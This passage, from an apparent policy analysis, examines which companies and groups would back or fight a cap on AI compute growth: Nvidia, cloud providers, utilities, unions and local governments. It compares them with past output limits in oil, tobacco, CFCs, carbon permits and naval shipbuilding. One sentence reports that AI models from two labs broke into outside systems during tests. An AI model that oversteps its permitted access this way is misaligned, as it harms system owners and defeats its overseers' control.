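Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue grew from $41.1 billion to $107.6 billion between July 2025 and October 2026, despite the loss of China. Once supply became the bottleneck, other customers wanted every chip Nvidia could make, so losing China probably reduced its total sales only slightly. A domestic compute cap would hurt Nvidia more because it would restrict the customers who replaced China.

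Nvidia has fought the controls anyway. In 2025 it publicly opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left the bill out of that year's defense law. Chipmakers and cloud providers won't always lobby on the same side. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

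Nvidia has also bargained with the Trump administration, which secured a share of the company's China revenue, as Henriques (2026) recalls in *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company*. When Huang lost his post in November 2026, Trump publicly called for him to get a second chance and later took credit for his return. Trump is unlikely to sign a law that cuts Nvidia's sales, because his administration gets part of the China revenue and he has involved himself in the choice of the company's chief executive.

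The controls have been hard to enforce. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A growth cap that counted only the chips in a developer's own buildings would also miss chips the developer used remotely.

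Huang said in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that Nvidia had developed technology to help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Regulators enforcing a cap would want chipmakers' sales records, but they would be relying on companies that lose money whenever they turn away a suspicious buyer.

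Senators from both parties attacked Huang at the hearing, so Nvidia may have less influence in Congress than it had a year ago. That doesn't mean Congress is ready for a cap. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, promised to fight to rein in "unlimited development" of AI, while Scott said that losing the race was not an option. They agreed on keeping chips from China, but that policy would still let American developers buy as many as they liked.

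### The sellers' public case against a slowdown

At a conference on September 15, Huang answered Amodei, "Run as fast as you can." He argued that new regulation was unnecessary and that companies worried about safety should hold back a product until they knew it was safe, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes the *Guardian*. The day before, Huang took a call from Trump on stage and told him that they would not let a slowdown happen.

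Holding back unsafe products is sensible advice that developers can follow without a new law. But it wouldn't have prevented the incidents that alarmed people in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The advice also ignores the pressure on a company that waits while its rivals don't. Nvidia doesn't face this pressure because it sells to all of those rivals.

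Huang's second argument concerns China. He told the Senate that America "must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology. He also said America should get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The argument has some merit, because Chinese firms that can't buy Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones, which may help local chipmakers improve.

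However, selling advanced chips to China makes an American slowdown riskier, if Amodei is right that a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back. Huang opposes the slowdown, and Nvidia has resisted export controls that would make it safer. He may sincerely hold both positions, but both also help Nvidia sell chips.

In July, Huang took up a third argument, for openness. On July 24 he rallied other companies to sign the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Microsoft and Meta backed it, and Google and OpenAI joined later. Huang argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Axios interprets his wider concern as a fear that a small group of gatekeepers will end up controlling AI.

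The letter is weak evidence of where its signatories stand on a cap. OpenAI signed it and helped word the employees' letter on pacing, which came out four days later. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, dismissed the earlier letter in *AI #179 Part 2* as empty talk and thought it was mainly an attempt to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He said much of the technology industry wanted somebody to "commoditize their complements". Complements are products that people use together, such as chips and models. When models are free, customers have more money to spend on the chips that run them.

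Nvidia acted on this interest in September, when it announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, for $12.9 billion (Kyal, 2026, *Nvidia postQ*). Nvidia's chips run the leading Chinese open models as well as American closed ones. Open models also suit buyers other than the hyperscalers. These buyers supply about half of Nvidia's data-center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*), and Kress, Nvidia's CFO, said they have no interest in designing their own chips.

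The worry about gatekeepers is still a good objection to a cap set relative to each company's own compute, but anyone mainly concerned about concentrated control could support a single ceiling for all companies. Open models don't disperse all the power in the industry, since Nvidia sells most of the chips their users need.

### Which interest would win at the divided firms

Nvidia has an interest in developers' profits as well as their orders. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, and Henriques reports that its equity stakes of all kinds have grown from about $7 billion to $99 billion. It has also agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a planned campus in Ohio if OpenAI defaults. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Kress expects the labs that Nvidia supports financially to provide roughly a quarter of its business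 next year.

Suppose a cap saves a developer one dollar of spending without reducing its revenue. A supplier that owns a share s of the developer gains s through its stake. If the supplier would have received a fraction r of the dollar, and keeps a fraction m of its sales as profit, it loses r·m. Its overall gain is

s − r·m.

Early reports put the total cost of the Ohio campus at more than $500 billion, of which $350 billion would go to Nvidia, so r is about 0.7. With m at 0.75, Nvidia loses about 52 cents of gross profit for every dollar OpenAI doesn't spend there. Even if all $99 billion of Nvidia's stakes were in OpenAI, they would amount to only 8% of its $1.25 trillion valuation, and Nvidia would get back 8 cents of each dollar saved. Huang has defended Nvidia's investments in AI companies as a way to make sure its chips power the best models, which also suggests that Nvidia holds the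 stakes to support its chip sales.

The guarantees give Nvidia more reason to oppose a cap that hurts developers' revenue, though the first of the Ohio guarantees won't take effect until Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. A cap on research could hurt Nvidia sooner through its $36 billion of agreements with smaller cloud providers. Nvidia has promised to pay for capacity that those providers can't rent to anyone else, so it would owe more if the cap caused a glut of chips.

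Microsoft's interests are more evenly balanced. It held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, though later fundraising has presumably reduced that share. If it still held 27%, it would lose overall whenever it earned more than 27 cents of profit on each dollar of computing that OpenAI no longer rented. If another customer rented that capacity at the same price, Microsoft would lose no rental profit and its stake would gain value. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents obtained by the *New York Times*, so it probably has a larger interest as Anthropic's cloud provider than as a shareholder.

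But Google also develops frontier models itself, and it saves the full amount of any money it doesn't have to spend on its own training. The table shows which interest would probably dominate at each company if a cap covered all the leading developers.

| Company | Cap on training runs or research | Cap on chip stocks | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | seller, loses orders if the cap is tight | seller, loses many orders | seller, loses little unless regulators block models |
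| Google | developer, saves on the race with its rivals | divided, its existing chips gain value but its cloud can't grow | developer, its own models need approval |
| Microsoft | landlord, can accept it if customers want the spare chips | landlord, can't fill its new data centers | landlord, keeps its tenants |
| Amazon | landlord, loses orders from OpenAI and Anthropic | landlord, can't fill its new data centers | landlord, keeps its tenants |

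Public statements by these companies' leaders roughly match the last column. In July, Hassabis, at Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models before release. In September, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, endorsed broader outside testing in a memo to staff and warned that companies must take time to make AI safe. Testing lets Microsoft and Google keep renting out all the chips they have. Google could go further and support a common cap on research, since a cap would save it money on its own models, but it would be asking Anthropic and OpenAI to rent less from its cloud.

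## Power companies, builders and host communities

Chips also need electricity and buildings, so a growth cap would affect power companies, construction workers, landowners and local governments. None of the utilities, power producers or building-trades unions discussed here has a known position on a compute cap. Their potential gains and losses are inferred from how they earn money and, for the unions, from their campaigns against bans on new data centers.

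### How a regulated utility earns money

Most Americans buy power from an investor-owned utility, a company with a local monopoly and rates set by a state commission. The rates cover operating costs, such as fuel and wages, generally without a profit. They also repay the utility's investment in plants and power lines and add a permitted return, which is its source of profit. PowerLines (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on utility bills, points out that this rewards a utility more for building new equipment than for getting more out of existing equipment.

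In Averch and Johnson's (1962) theory, a monopoly whose permitted return is higher than its cost of capital uses more capital than the cheapest method would need, because extra capital raises the profit it may earn. They applied the theory to telephone and telegraph companies, and also found that such a monopoly has a reason to expand into other regulated markets even at a loss. Similarly, a utility might offer a data center a rate below cost if its other customers made up the difference.

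Suppose a utility spends $10 billion on plant for a data center, half of it shareholders' money and half borrowed. At an allowed return of 10%, shareholders earn $500 million in the first year, and less in later years as customers gradually repay the investment. If they could earn 8% elsewhere at similar risk, building the plant gains them only the extra 2%, or $100 million a year at first. They would lose roughly that amount if a cap stopped the project before construction began.

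The customers' bill is larger because it also covers interest and repayment. If the debt costs 5% and the plant lasts 40 years, these add $250 million each, bringing the total to $1 billion in the first year before taxes, fuel and maintenance. If the data center never comes, and the commission decides the investment was reasonable when the utility made it, the other customers have to pay. PowerLines calculates that households account for 47% of American spending on electricity. At that share, a utility with two million homes would charge each of them about $235 a year for a plant they did not need. If the commission instead refuses to let the utility charge for an unused plant, shareholders could lose much of their $5 billion.

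### What utilities plan to build

PowerLines reviewed 51 investor-owned utilities and found plans to invest at least $1.4 trillion through 2030, up from $1.1 trillion in the previous year's plans. Lehmann, Lowrey and Doerr (2026), analysts at S&P Global, forecast about $1.3 trillion. Neither total separates out spending for data centers. In PowerLines' review, 32 utilities named data centers and growing demand as a main reason for their spending, 28 named extreme weather and grid resilience, and 16 named aging equipment. Utilities could name more than one reason. Much of this spending would probably go ahead under any cap, because many utilities are also investing for reasons other than data centers.

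Some companies depend on data centers far more than others. American Electric Power (AEP) now plans to invest $100 billion through 2031 (dpa-AFX 2026, *AEP Announces $100 Bln Five-Year Capital Plan; Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook*). Earlier in the year, it expected data centers to account for 88% of its demand growth by 2030. By October, its contracts with large customers had reached 84 gigawatts (Howland 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). Duke Energy's $103 billion plan relies heavily on new gas plants, and its pipeline of large customers totals 15.4 gigawatts (Penrod 2026, *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan*).

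These pipelines are much larger than today's industry. The Edison Electric Institute (2025), the utilities' trade group, cited an estimate that all American data centers had 20.6 gigawatts of operating capacity, with another 6.4 under construction and 46 planned. AEP's contracts alone, which include some factories, come to four times the operating total. Either its customers will take many years to build or many of them won't build at all. Many of the projects canceled under a cap might therefore never have been built anyway, and AEP might lose less than one would expect from its contracts.

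Forecasters expect data centers' electricity use to grow rapidly. According to congress.wiki's (2026) summary of a Senate resolution introduced in March, data centers used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, over 4% of American electricity, and could use about 12% by 2028. Morningstar (2026) forecasts that their demand will quadruple by 2030.

How much of this growth a cap would prevent depends on what the cap limits. If a developer moves its chips from training to serving customers, the utility sells it about as much power as before. In the earlier example, a developer wants 200 more units of compute. If announced before the developer orders, a cap on training and research would cut those orders by 35%, and a cap on all chips would cut them by 70%. If every chip used the same amount of power, new demand for power would fall by about the same proportions.

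Utilities may also see a national cap differently from a local ban. PPL, which serves parts of Kentucky and Pennsylvania, has about 50 gigawatts of potential new demand, mostly from data centers. Its chief executive, Vincent Sorgi, suggested that restrictions in other regions could bring it more projects (DiGangi, 2026, *PPL increases capital plan to $25B with proposed Kentucky gas plant*). A moratorium in New York could therefore help PPL, but a national cap on chips would leave all utilities competing for fewer projects.

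### Power producers, fuel suppliers and grid operators

Independent power producers own plants but have no captive customers and no guaranteed return. They sell at market prices or under contracts, so they profit when power is scarce. Suppose a producer sells 80 terawatt-hours a year at the market price. If a cap on chips lowered that price by $10 per megawatt-hour, the producer would lose $800 million a year in revenue, even if its plants were already paid off. Such a company might oppose a limit on compute because it reduces demand for power, yet welcome limits on new power plants because they keep power scarce.

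Producers that are expanding have more at risk. Analysts expected Constellation Energy, which owns many of America's nuclear plants, to increase its capital spending by 128% in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). If demand then fell short, Constellation couldn't pass the cost on to households, as a regulated utility sometimes can. A long fixed-price contract would protect it for as long as the contract lasted and the buyer could pay.

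Gas suppliers care more than utilities do about whether the chips are running, because an idle gas plant can still earn its regulated owner a return but burns no gas. Makers of gas turbines and reactors depend on orders for new plants, so they would lose if a cap led utilities to postpone those orders. A cap of two or three years might end before a new reactor could be finished, but a utility unsure about future demand might still not order one.

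Grid operators, which balance supply and demand across whole regions, are the part of the power industry most likely to benefit. Most are nonprofits that earn nothing extra when demand grows, and several are short of generating capacity. A cap on chips would give them more time to connect new plants and lines, but a cap on training alone could make their job harder if chips moved to inference, because developers can pause a training run when power is short more easily than they can turn away customers.

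### Who pays if the data center never comes

State commissions have started to move the risk of unused plants back to data centers through large-load tariffs, which are special rates for very large customers. A typical tariff makes the customer pay for a minimum share of the capacity it reserved, whether or not it uses the power. In March 2026, large cloud and AI companies also signed the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for capacity built for them even if they didn't use it.

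In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill based partly on the pledge, as ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), a committee version, sets out the standard for computing sites that need at least 100 megawatts. The sites' rates would have to recover the full cost of any new plant or lines they required, even if the sites left early, and the sites would have to provide guarantees or money before the utility built anything. The standard would apply only to customers that requested or signed a contract after the law took effect, so it wouldn't cover AEP's existing contracts.

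States would have to consider this standard within two years, but they could reject it. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and wanted a mandatory rule. On September 30, the bill received 57 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance (Roll Call 2026, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*). Its failure may not matter much. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

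The table shows who would pay for the $10 billion plant in the first year if the data center never came, assuming the commission lets the utility recover its costs and a data center that promised to pay can do so.

| Arrangement | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Shareholders earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rates | nothing | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Minimum payment of 80% | $800 million | $200 million | $500 million |
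| Full cost, with guarantees | $1 billion | nothing | $500 million |
| Data center pays for the plant up front | $10 billion, once | nothing | nothing |

Firmer contracts should make a utility less worried about a cap on chips imposed after it has built a plant, because it can collect from the data center. Without them, it might have to ask its other customers for $1 billion in the first year, nearly half of it from households, and the commission might refuse. But contracts for existing plants don't guarantee demand for future ones. A utility that expected to keep building for data centers would still lose the $100 million a year from each canceled project, so it would probably still oppose a cap, though less strongly.

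Payment up front would do more to weaken a utility's opposition. Utilities generally can't earn a return on equipment a customer has paid for, so shareholders would have no money at risk and no profit to lose. The House bill allows either guarantees or up-front contributions, and a utility that wants to earn a return would presumably prefer guarantees.

These contracts protect households, but they could also make OpenAI or Anthropic fight harder against a binding cap, because a developer that owes minimum payments for power as well as for chips has more to lose from one. The protection is also weakest under a cap, when a utility needs it most, because many large customers would be hit at once and some might not be able to pay.

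The utilities may not want to lead a public fight. Lutz (2026) reported in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* that after the November elections, in which data centers were a major issue, executives stopped promoting their data-center pipelines and stressed affordability and other sources of growth. Their trade group says new customers spread the cost of the grid more widely, which would serve as an argument against a cap. If a utility's grid costs $4 billion a year and it sells 50 terawatt-hours, it has to collect 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. Selling another 10 terawatt-hours would reduce that to 6.7 cents, but only if serving the new customer required no new equipment. PowerLines agrees that growth can lower rates when regulators control the spending.

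### Building trades

Construction unions have been the data-center industry's most active allies outside the technology business. Electrical subcontractors receive between 45% and 70% of the cost of building a typical data center, according to *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026) by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). Union officials told Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, that data centers provide at least half the working hours of the IBEW's local branch around Washington, D.C., and at least 40% for the building trades of central Ohio. A boilermakers' branch in southwestern Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices after recruiting none for four years.

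A growth cap would affect builders sooner than the owners of finished data centers, because builders' work depends on how much capacity developers add each year. In the earlier example, the developer can still add compute under a cap on all chips, but the builders have 70% less work. At 1.6-fold growth, the developer's yearly additions would not pass the 200 units it had planned until the fourth year. Developers could also use part of their allowance by putting better chips into existing buildings, which would create less construction work. A cap on training that left developers free to build would hurt the unions far less.

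The unions' lobbying is consistent with this interest. Levy reports that they opposed a moratorium in Maine, a proposal in Illinois to make data centers supply their own energy, and an end to Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers. The IBEW urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban on construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. When Representative Frank Pallone backed a national moratorium in July, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union promised to fight it (UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026)).

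In September, unions joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data center operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance, which will campaign in seven states. The alliance offers to help write standards for data centers and hopes to prevent moratoriums in return, as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI expects a slowdown that still lets it build data centers.

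The unions support some rules on data centers. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU, 2026) endorsed the Power for the People Act, a Senate bill that would set labor standards for data-center construction and, according to a summary by congress.wiki (2026), make data centers pay for local grid upgrades. The federation might accept a cap that came with guaranteed union work on power plants and grid repairs, though no one appears to have offered such a deal.

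Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, answered critics who thought unions had become too close to technology companies by telling Levy that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built." That is a good reason for one union not to refuse the work alone, but it doesn't apply to a legal cap, which would stop other builders too. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a split between the trades that build data centers and the workers whose jobs AI threatens, so labor would probably not take a single side on a cap.

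### Landowners and local governments

Landowners who have already sold their sites would keep the money under any limit, but those who have sold only an option, which gives a developer the right to buy later, would keep the fee and could lose the sale. At the end of 2025, seven times as much American capacity was planned as was under construction, so many owners were probably still waiting for a buyer to commit. A cap on chips would hurt these owners more than a cap on training, because developers would need fewer new sites if chips were capped.

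Local governments can gain a lot of tax revenue from data centers. In rural Richland Parish, Louisiana, added tax revenue from a data center's development paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000, according to Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Scalise represents Louisiana and was arguing that communities do well when they welcome data centers, so Richland may be an unusually favorable case. Still, a school board that receives that much money has a strong reason to oppose anything that threatens it.

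How much a cap on chips would threaten a local government's revenue depends on what it taxes. Revenue from sales taxes on materials and workers' spending falls when construction ends, and a cap could end construction early. Property taxes on a finished data center would continue, though they could fall if the equipment lost value. A county that has only approved a data center would therefore have more to lose than one where a data center is already running. Like a utility without a minimum-payment tariff, a county that borrowed to build roads and schools for an expected campus could be left with the cost if the campus were not built.

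Builders and local governments both want data centers but can disagree about taxing them. Virginia's tax exemption helped attract projects that employ union members, but it also gives up revenue the state could have collected. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* quotes the IBEW telling its members that bans make communities "lose critical tax revenue". That argument is weaker where unions have lobbied to keep data centers from paying some of the tax.

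## Past industries whose leading firms supported or fought output limits

No company has yet operated under a limit on AI compute, so forecasts of who would back one rest mostly on incentives and public statements. Companies in older industries have faced limits on what they could produce, emit or advertise, and we know a good deal about how they responded. The largest oil companies in Texas and the American cigarette makers backed the limits on their industries. DuPont fought limits on its refrigerant chemicals for more than a decade and then changed sides. European power companies profited from a limit governments imposed on them, and American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist who worked against one.

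### Texas oil in the 1930s

An oil field often lies under land with many owners, and American law gave the oil to whoever pumped it out. Each company therefore drilled fast, before its neighbors could drain the oil from under its land. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) covers five fields in Oklahoma and Texas. In one, Hendrick, companies drilled one well per 10 acres, at $57,000 each, when one per 80 acres would have been enough. Fast pumping also lowered the underground pressure, which trapped oil that slower pumping would have recovered.

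Oil prices collapsed after a prospector found the huge East Texas field in October 1930. By the next summer, a barrel sold for 6 cents but cost about 80 cents to produce, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*.

Large oil companies wanted prorationing, in which a regulator or the companies set a field's total output and divide it among the producers. A company that owned much of a field suffered most of the damage from its own overpumping, while a small one could pump oil that drained from its neighbors' land. When 20 companies on the Seminole field voted on drilling limits in 1927, the 16 in favor owned 73% of the wells. Three of the four opponents had only 2 of the 447 wells between them. In East Texas, Libecap and Wiggins identified more than 50 companies that broke the limits or challenged them in court, and only one of them was among the 24 largest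 on the field. The split wasn't complete, since a meeting of 1,200 East Texas producers voted unanimously in August 1931 to ask the governor for martial law.

The two sides also disagreed about how to share the total. Quotas based on past output would have frozen small companies' shares, much as an own-base cap would freeze a follower's. Regulators usually won small companies' support by giving each well a quota instead, which let a company raise its share by drilling more. East Texas companies drilled so many wells that the regulator had to cut the quota from 225 barrels a day per well in September 1931 to 37 by December 1932. A congressional committee later counted 23,000 unnecessary wells on the field, which cost $26,000 each, or about $600 million in total.

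The limits raised prices when producers obeyed them. After Texas allowed its regulator in late 1932 to limit output to match demand, the price of oil rose from 10 cents to 85 cents a barrel, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. At the higher price, a producer could pump 88% less oil and earn the same revenue as before. But illegal production soon drove the price down, to 4 cents in May 1933.

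Prices became more stable after the federal government stepped in. Libecap's *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (1989) describes the result as a government-sponsored cartel that lasted almost 40 years. The large companies would have designed it differently. Political pressure shifted production from low-cost to high-cost producers, which reduced the cartel's total profit, according to Libecap and Smith's *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (2001). The limits also didn't keep newcomers out, and by early 1933 more than 1,000 companies were operating in East Texas.

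Governments had to use force to control outside producers. The governor of Texas sent 1,100 soldiers to shut down the East Texas field in August 1931, and in 1933 the federal government banned interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil produced above quota. By 1955 crude imports had reached 11% of American production, and state regulators were asking Congress to restrict them.

Libecap and Wiggins found that success depended mainly on how concentrated a field was. They measured this by the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated,

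N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one company's share of the field. Four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would count as 3.3. Companies reached private agreements where N was below 5. States could enforce limits where it was about 10 to 12, but in East Texas, where it was 65, they needed troops. Goldstein and Salib count three or four companies at the AI frontier, so on this measure a limit on frontier developers should be fairly easy to enforce. It would get harder as others caught up. On the Oklahoma City field, 57 new companies joined the original 10 in just over two years, and the private agreement fell apart.

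### Cigarette advertising on television and radio

In the late 1960s, six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes and competed mostly through advertising. They said their commercials persuaded smokers to switch brands and didn't create new smokers. This claim served their interests, but *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron 1979) largely supports it. The companies' average yearly spending on advertising rose by about half between 1956–63 and 1964–71, while smoking declined.

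From 1968, a Federal Communications Commission ruling required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 2.6% a year over the next three years. A company that stopped advertising while its rivals continued would have lost customers to them, but every commercial it ran helped put more anti-smoking messages on the air.

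In July 1969 the cigarette industry's spokesman, Joseph Cullman, told the Senate that the companies would stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970 if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress banned the commercials starting in January 1971. The investment firm Smith, Barney had estimated in 1968 that a ban would raise earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller rivals, Liggett and Myers and P. Lorillard.

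The main business opposition to the ban came from broadcasters, who were losing the advertising revenue. They proposed a four-year phaseout, which the cigarette makers rejected, and six radio companies then sued to overturn the ban. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled against them in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971). The dissenting judge, J. Skelly Wright, called the law a "dramatic legislative coup for the tobacco industry" and put the industry's savings on advertising at about $250 million. Under a compute cap, Nvidia would be in a position similar to the broadcasters', because it would lose revenue from chip sales.

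The law banned broadcast advertising for every company, so there were no quotas to divide among them. Established companies, however, kept the brands they had already built.

The saving may not have lasted. The industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and Doron says that spending stayed low for the next five years. But *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011), which uses company records disclosed in tobacco lawsuits, finds that spending passed its old level within five years. In Qi's journal article, a model of the industry attributes 74% of the rebound to the dynamics of competition and 26% to learning. Economists also disagree about profits. Some find that the ban raised them significantly, while others find no sign of a gain in tobacco companies' share prices.

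There is better evidence that the ban steadied the market. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (Holak and Reddy, 1986) found that smokers became much more likely to keep buying the same brand, and suggested that this could keep new companies out. According to *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999), advertising had stimulated competition before the ban. But six companies already had nearly the whole market, so the ban can at most have protected existing concentration.

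Enforcement was simple because broadcasters needed federal licenses. The law also protected the companies by stopping states from regulating cigarette advertising more strictly. Companies could still advertise cigarettes in newspapers and magazines, and much of the advertising money went there.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. It had more than half of American capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, warned of the cost to the economy, and in 1980 helped set up a trade association to resist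 further rules.

CFC producers lost the fight over aerosols when consumer companies and regulators ended most American use of CFCs in spray cans. This left the producers' factories with spare capacity, and for more than a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation.

DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFCs. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica a year earlier, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growing CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer. The company also had commercial reasons. It had identified substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, because customers wouldn't pay more while they could still buy CFCs. Only governments could create a market for the substitutes, which were likely to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs,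 with fewer competitors and higher margins.

DuPont also feared a stricter American law if it did nothing, so it accepted the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was seeking 10. In 1988, after the evidence had grown stronger, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its managers said that they had acted only because of the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think that profit, politics and science all mattered, which fits the timing better, because the company had known of the theory for 12 years before it backed a limit.

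The Protocol required countries to halve production from its 1986 level. In December 1987, EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) required American companies to report what they had made, imported and exported in 1986. That year was already over, so nobody could earn a bigger quota by producing more. A later EPA rule (1992) gave allowances to companies that had produced or imported the chemicals in the base years, so new companies started with none. The rule also reduced the allowances over time.

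In 1988, EPA officials estimated that the limits could bring CFC makers an extra $7.2 billion in profits through higher prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. They proposed fees to recover the money, partly so that producers wouldn't stall to prolong the profits, and Congress later imposed a tax. The substitutes also earned DuPont less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, who had bought DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip cleaning them. Congress then restricted HCFCs, a group of substitutes that DuPont had planned to use to meet as much as 40% of future demand.

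Maxwell and Briscoe count small CFC producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers from the Montreal Protocol, because they couldn't make the substitutes. Rich countries set up a fund to persuade poorer ones to join the treaty, but refused to make companies license their technology. DuPont's support also depended on an assurance that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

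### European power companies and free carbon permits

The European Union began limiting carbon emissions from power stations and heavy industry in 2005. The power companies were not in trouble beforehand, and governments imposed the limit to reduce emissions. Each company had to hand over a tradable permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer point out in *Options to address concerns regarding EU ETS–induced increases in power prices* that companies received almost all the permits they needed for free in the first three years, yet electricity prices rose significantly.

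A free permit still has a cost to the company that uses it, because the company could have sold it. Suppose permits trade at €20 per tonne and the price of electricity depends on gas-fired power stations that emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Those stations will add €8 to their price, so every other station can charge €8 more too. A coal station that emits 0.9 tonnes needs €18 of permits for each megawatt-hour it sells, so it is €10 worse off if it has to buy them and €8 better off if it gets them free. A nuclear station gains €8 either way because it needs no permits.

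Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) estimated in *CO2 cost pass through and windfall profits in the power sector* that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 40% and 100% of the value of their CO2 permits, adding €3 to €18 to the price of a megawatt-hour. The lower figure was raised to 60% in the published version. A company that sold 100 terawatt-hours a year would take in an extra €1 billion if the price rose by €10 per megawatt-hour. New companies could enter by buying permits, but they had to compete with companies that had received theirs for free.

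The European Commission eventually became convinced that power companies were profiting unfairly from their free permits and decided to make them buy permits at auction, according to CE Delft (2021). Heavy industry kept its free permits because officials believed that it couldn't pass on the cost to customers, though CE Delft notes that no study had checked this. Carbon Market Watch's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* later estimated that passing on costs had been the largest source of extra profit for those industries too.

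Power companies could raise prices because foreign competitors had limited access to their customers. Leading AI developers don't have that protection.

### Shipbuilders and the 1927 naval conference

Like chipmakers today, shipbuilders sold to buyers who were racing each other. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to limit their cruisers and other smaller warships. Time's *Army & Navy* noted that more cruisers meant more work and profit for American shipyards.

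William Shearer, a lobbyist for a bigger navy, spent six weeks at the conference and tried to keep the American and British delegations apart. Two years later he sued three shipbuilding companies for $257,655 he said they still owed him, according to Time's *National Affairs*. The Senate began an investigation. The president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation testified that Shearer had received about $46,750, according to the Australian Press Association. American shipbuilders had also spent $143,000 seeking a law to support merchant shipping.

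The companies said they had wanted only an observer. Charles Schwab, the chairman of Bethlehem Steel, called the hiring "most unwise" and said he had learned of it many months later. The payments show what some managers hoped for, but not that their boards had a policy of wrecking the conference.

The conference was trying to divide tonnage between countries, not companies, and it failed because the Americans and British couldn't agree on cruisers. Shearer took credit for the failure when he wanted to be paid. The Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist* reported that he said under oath that he did not claim to have broken up the conference. He had good reason to exaggerate his role when seeking payment and to play it down under oath. With no treaty, there were no quotas to enforce and no outsiders to control, and by early 1929 Congress had approved 15 new cruisers. Whatever effect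 the lobbying had, the three governments agreed on a limit in London in 1930.

### New York's taxi licenses

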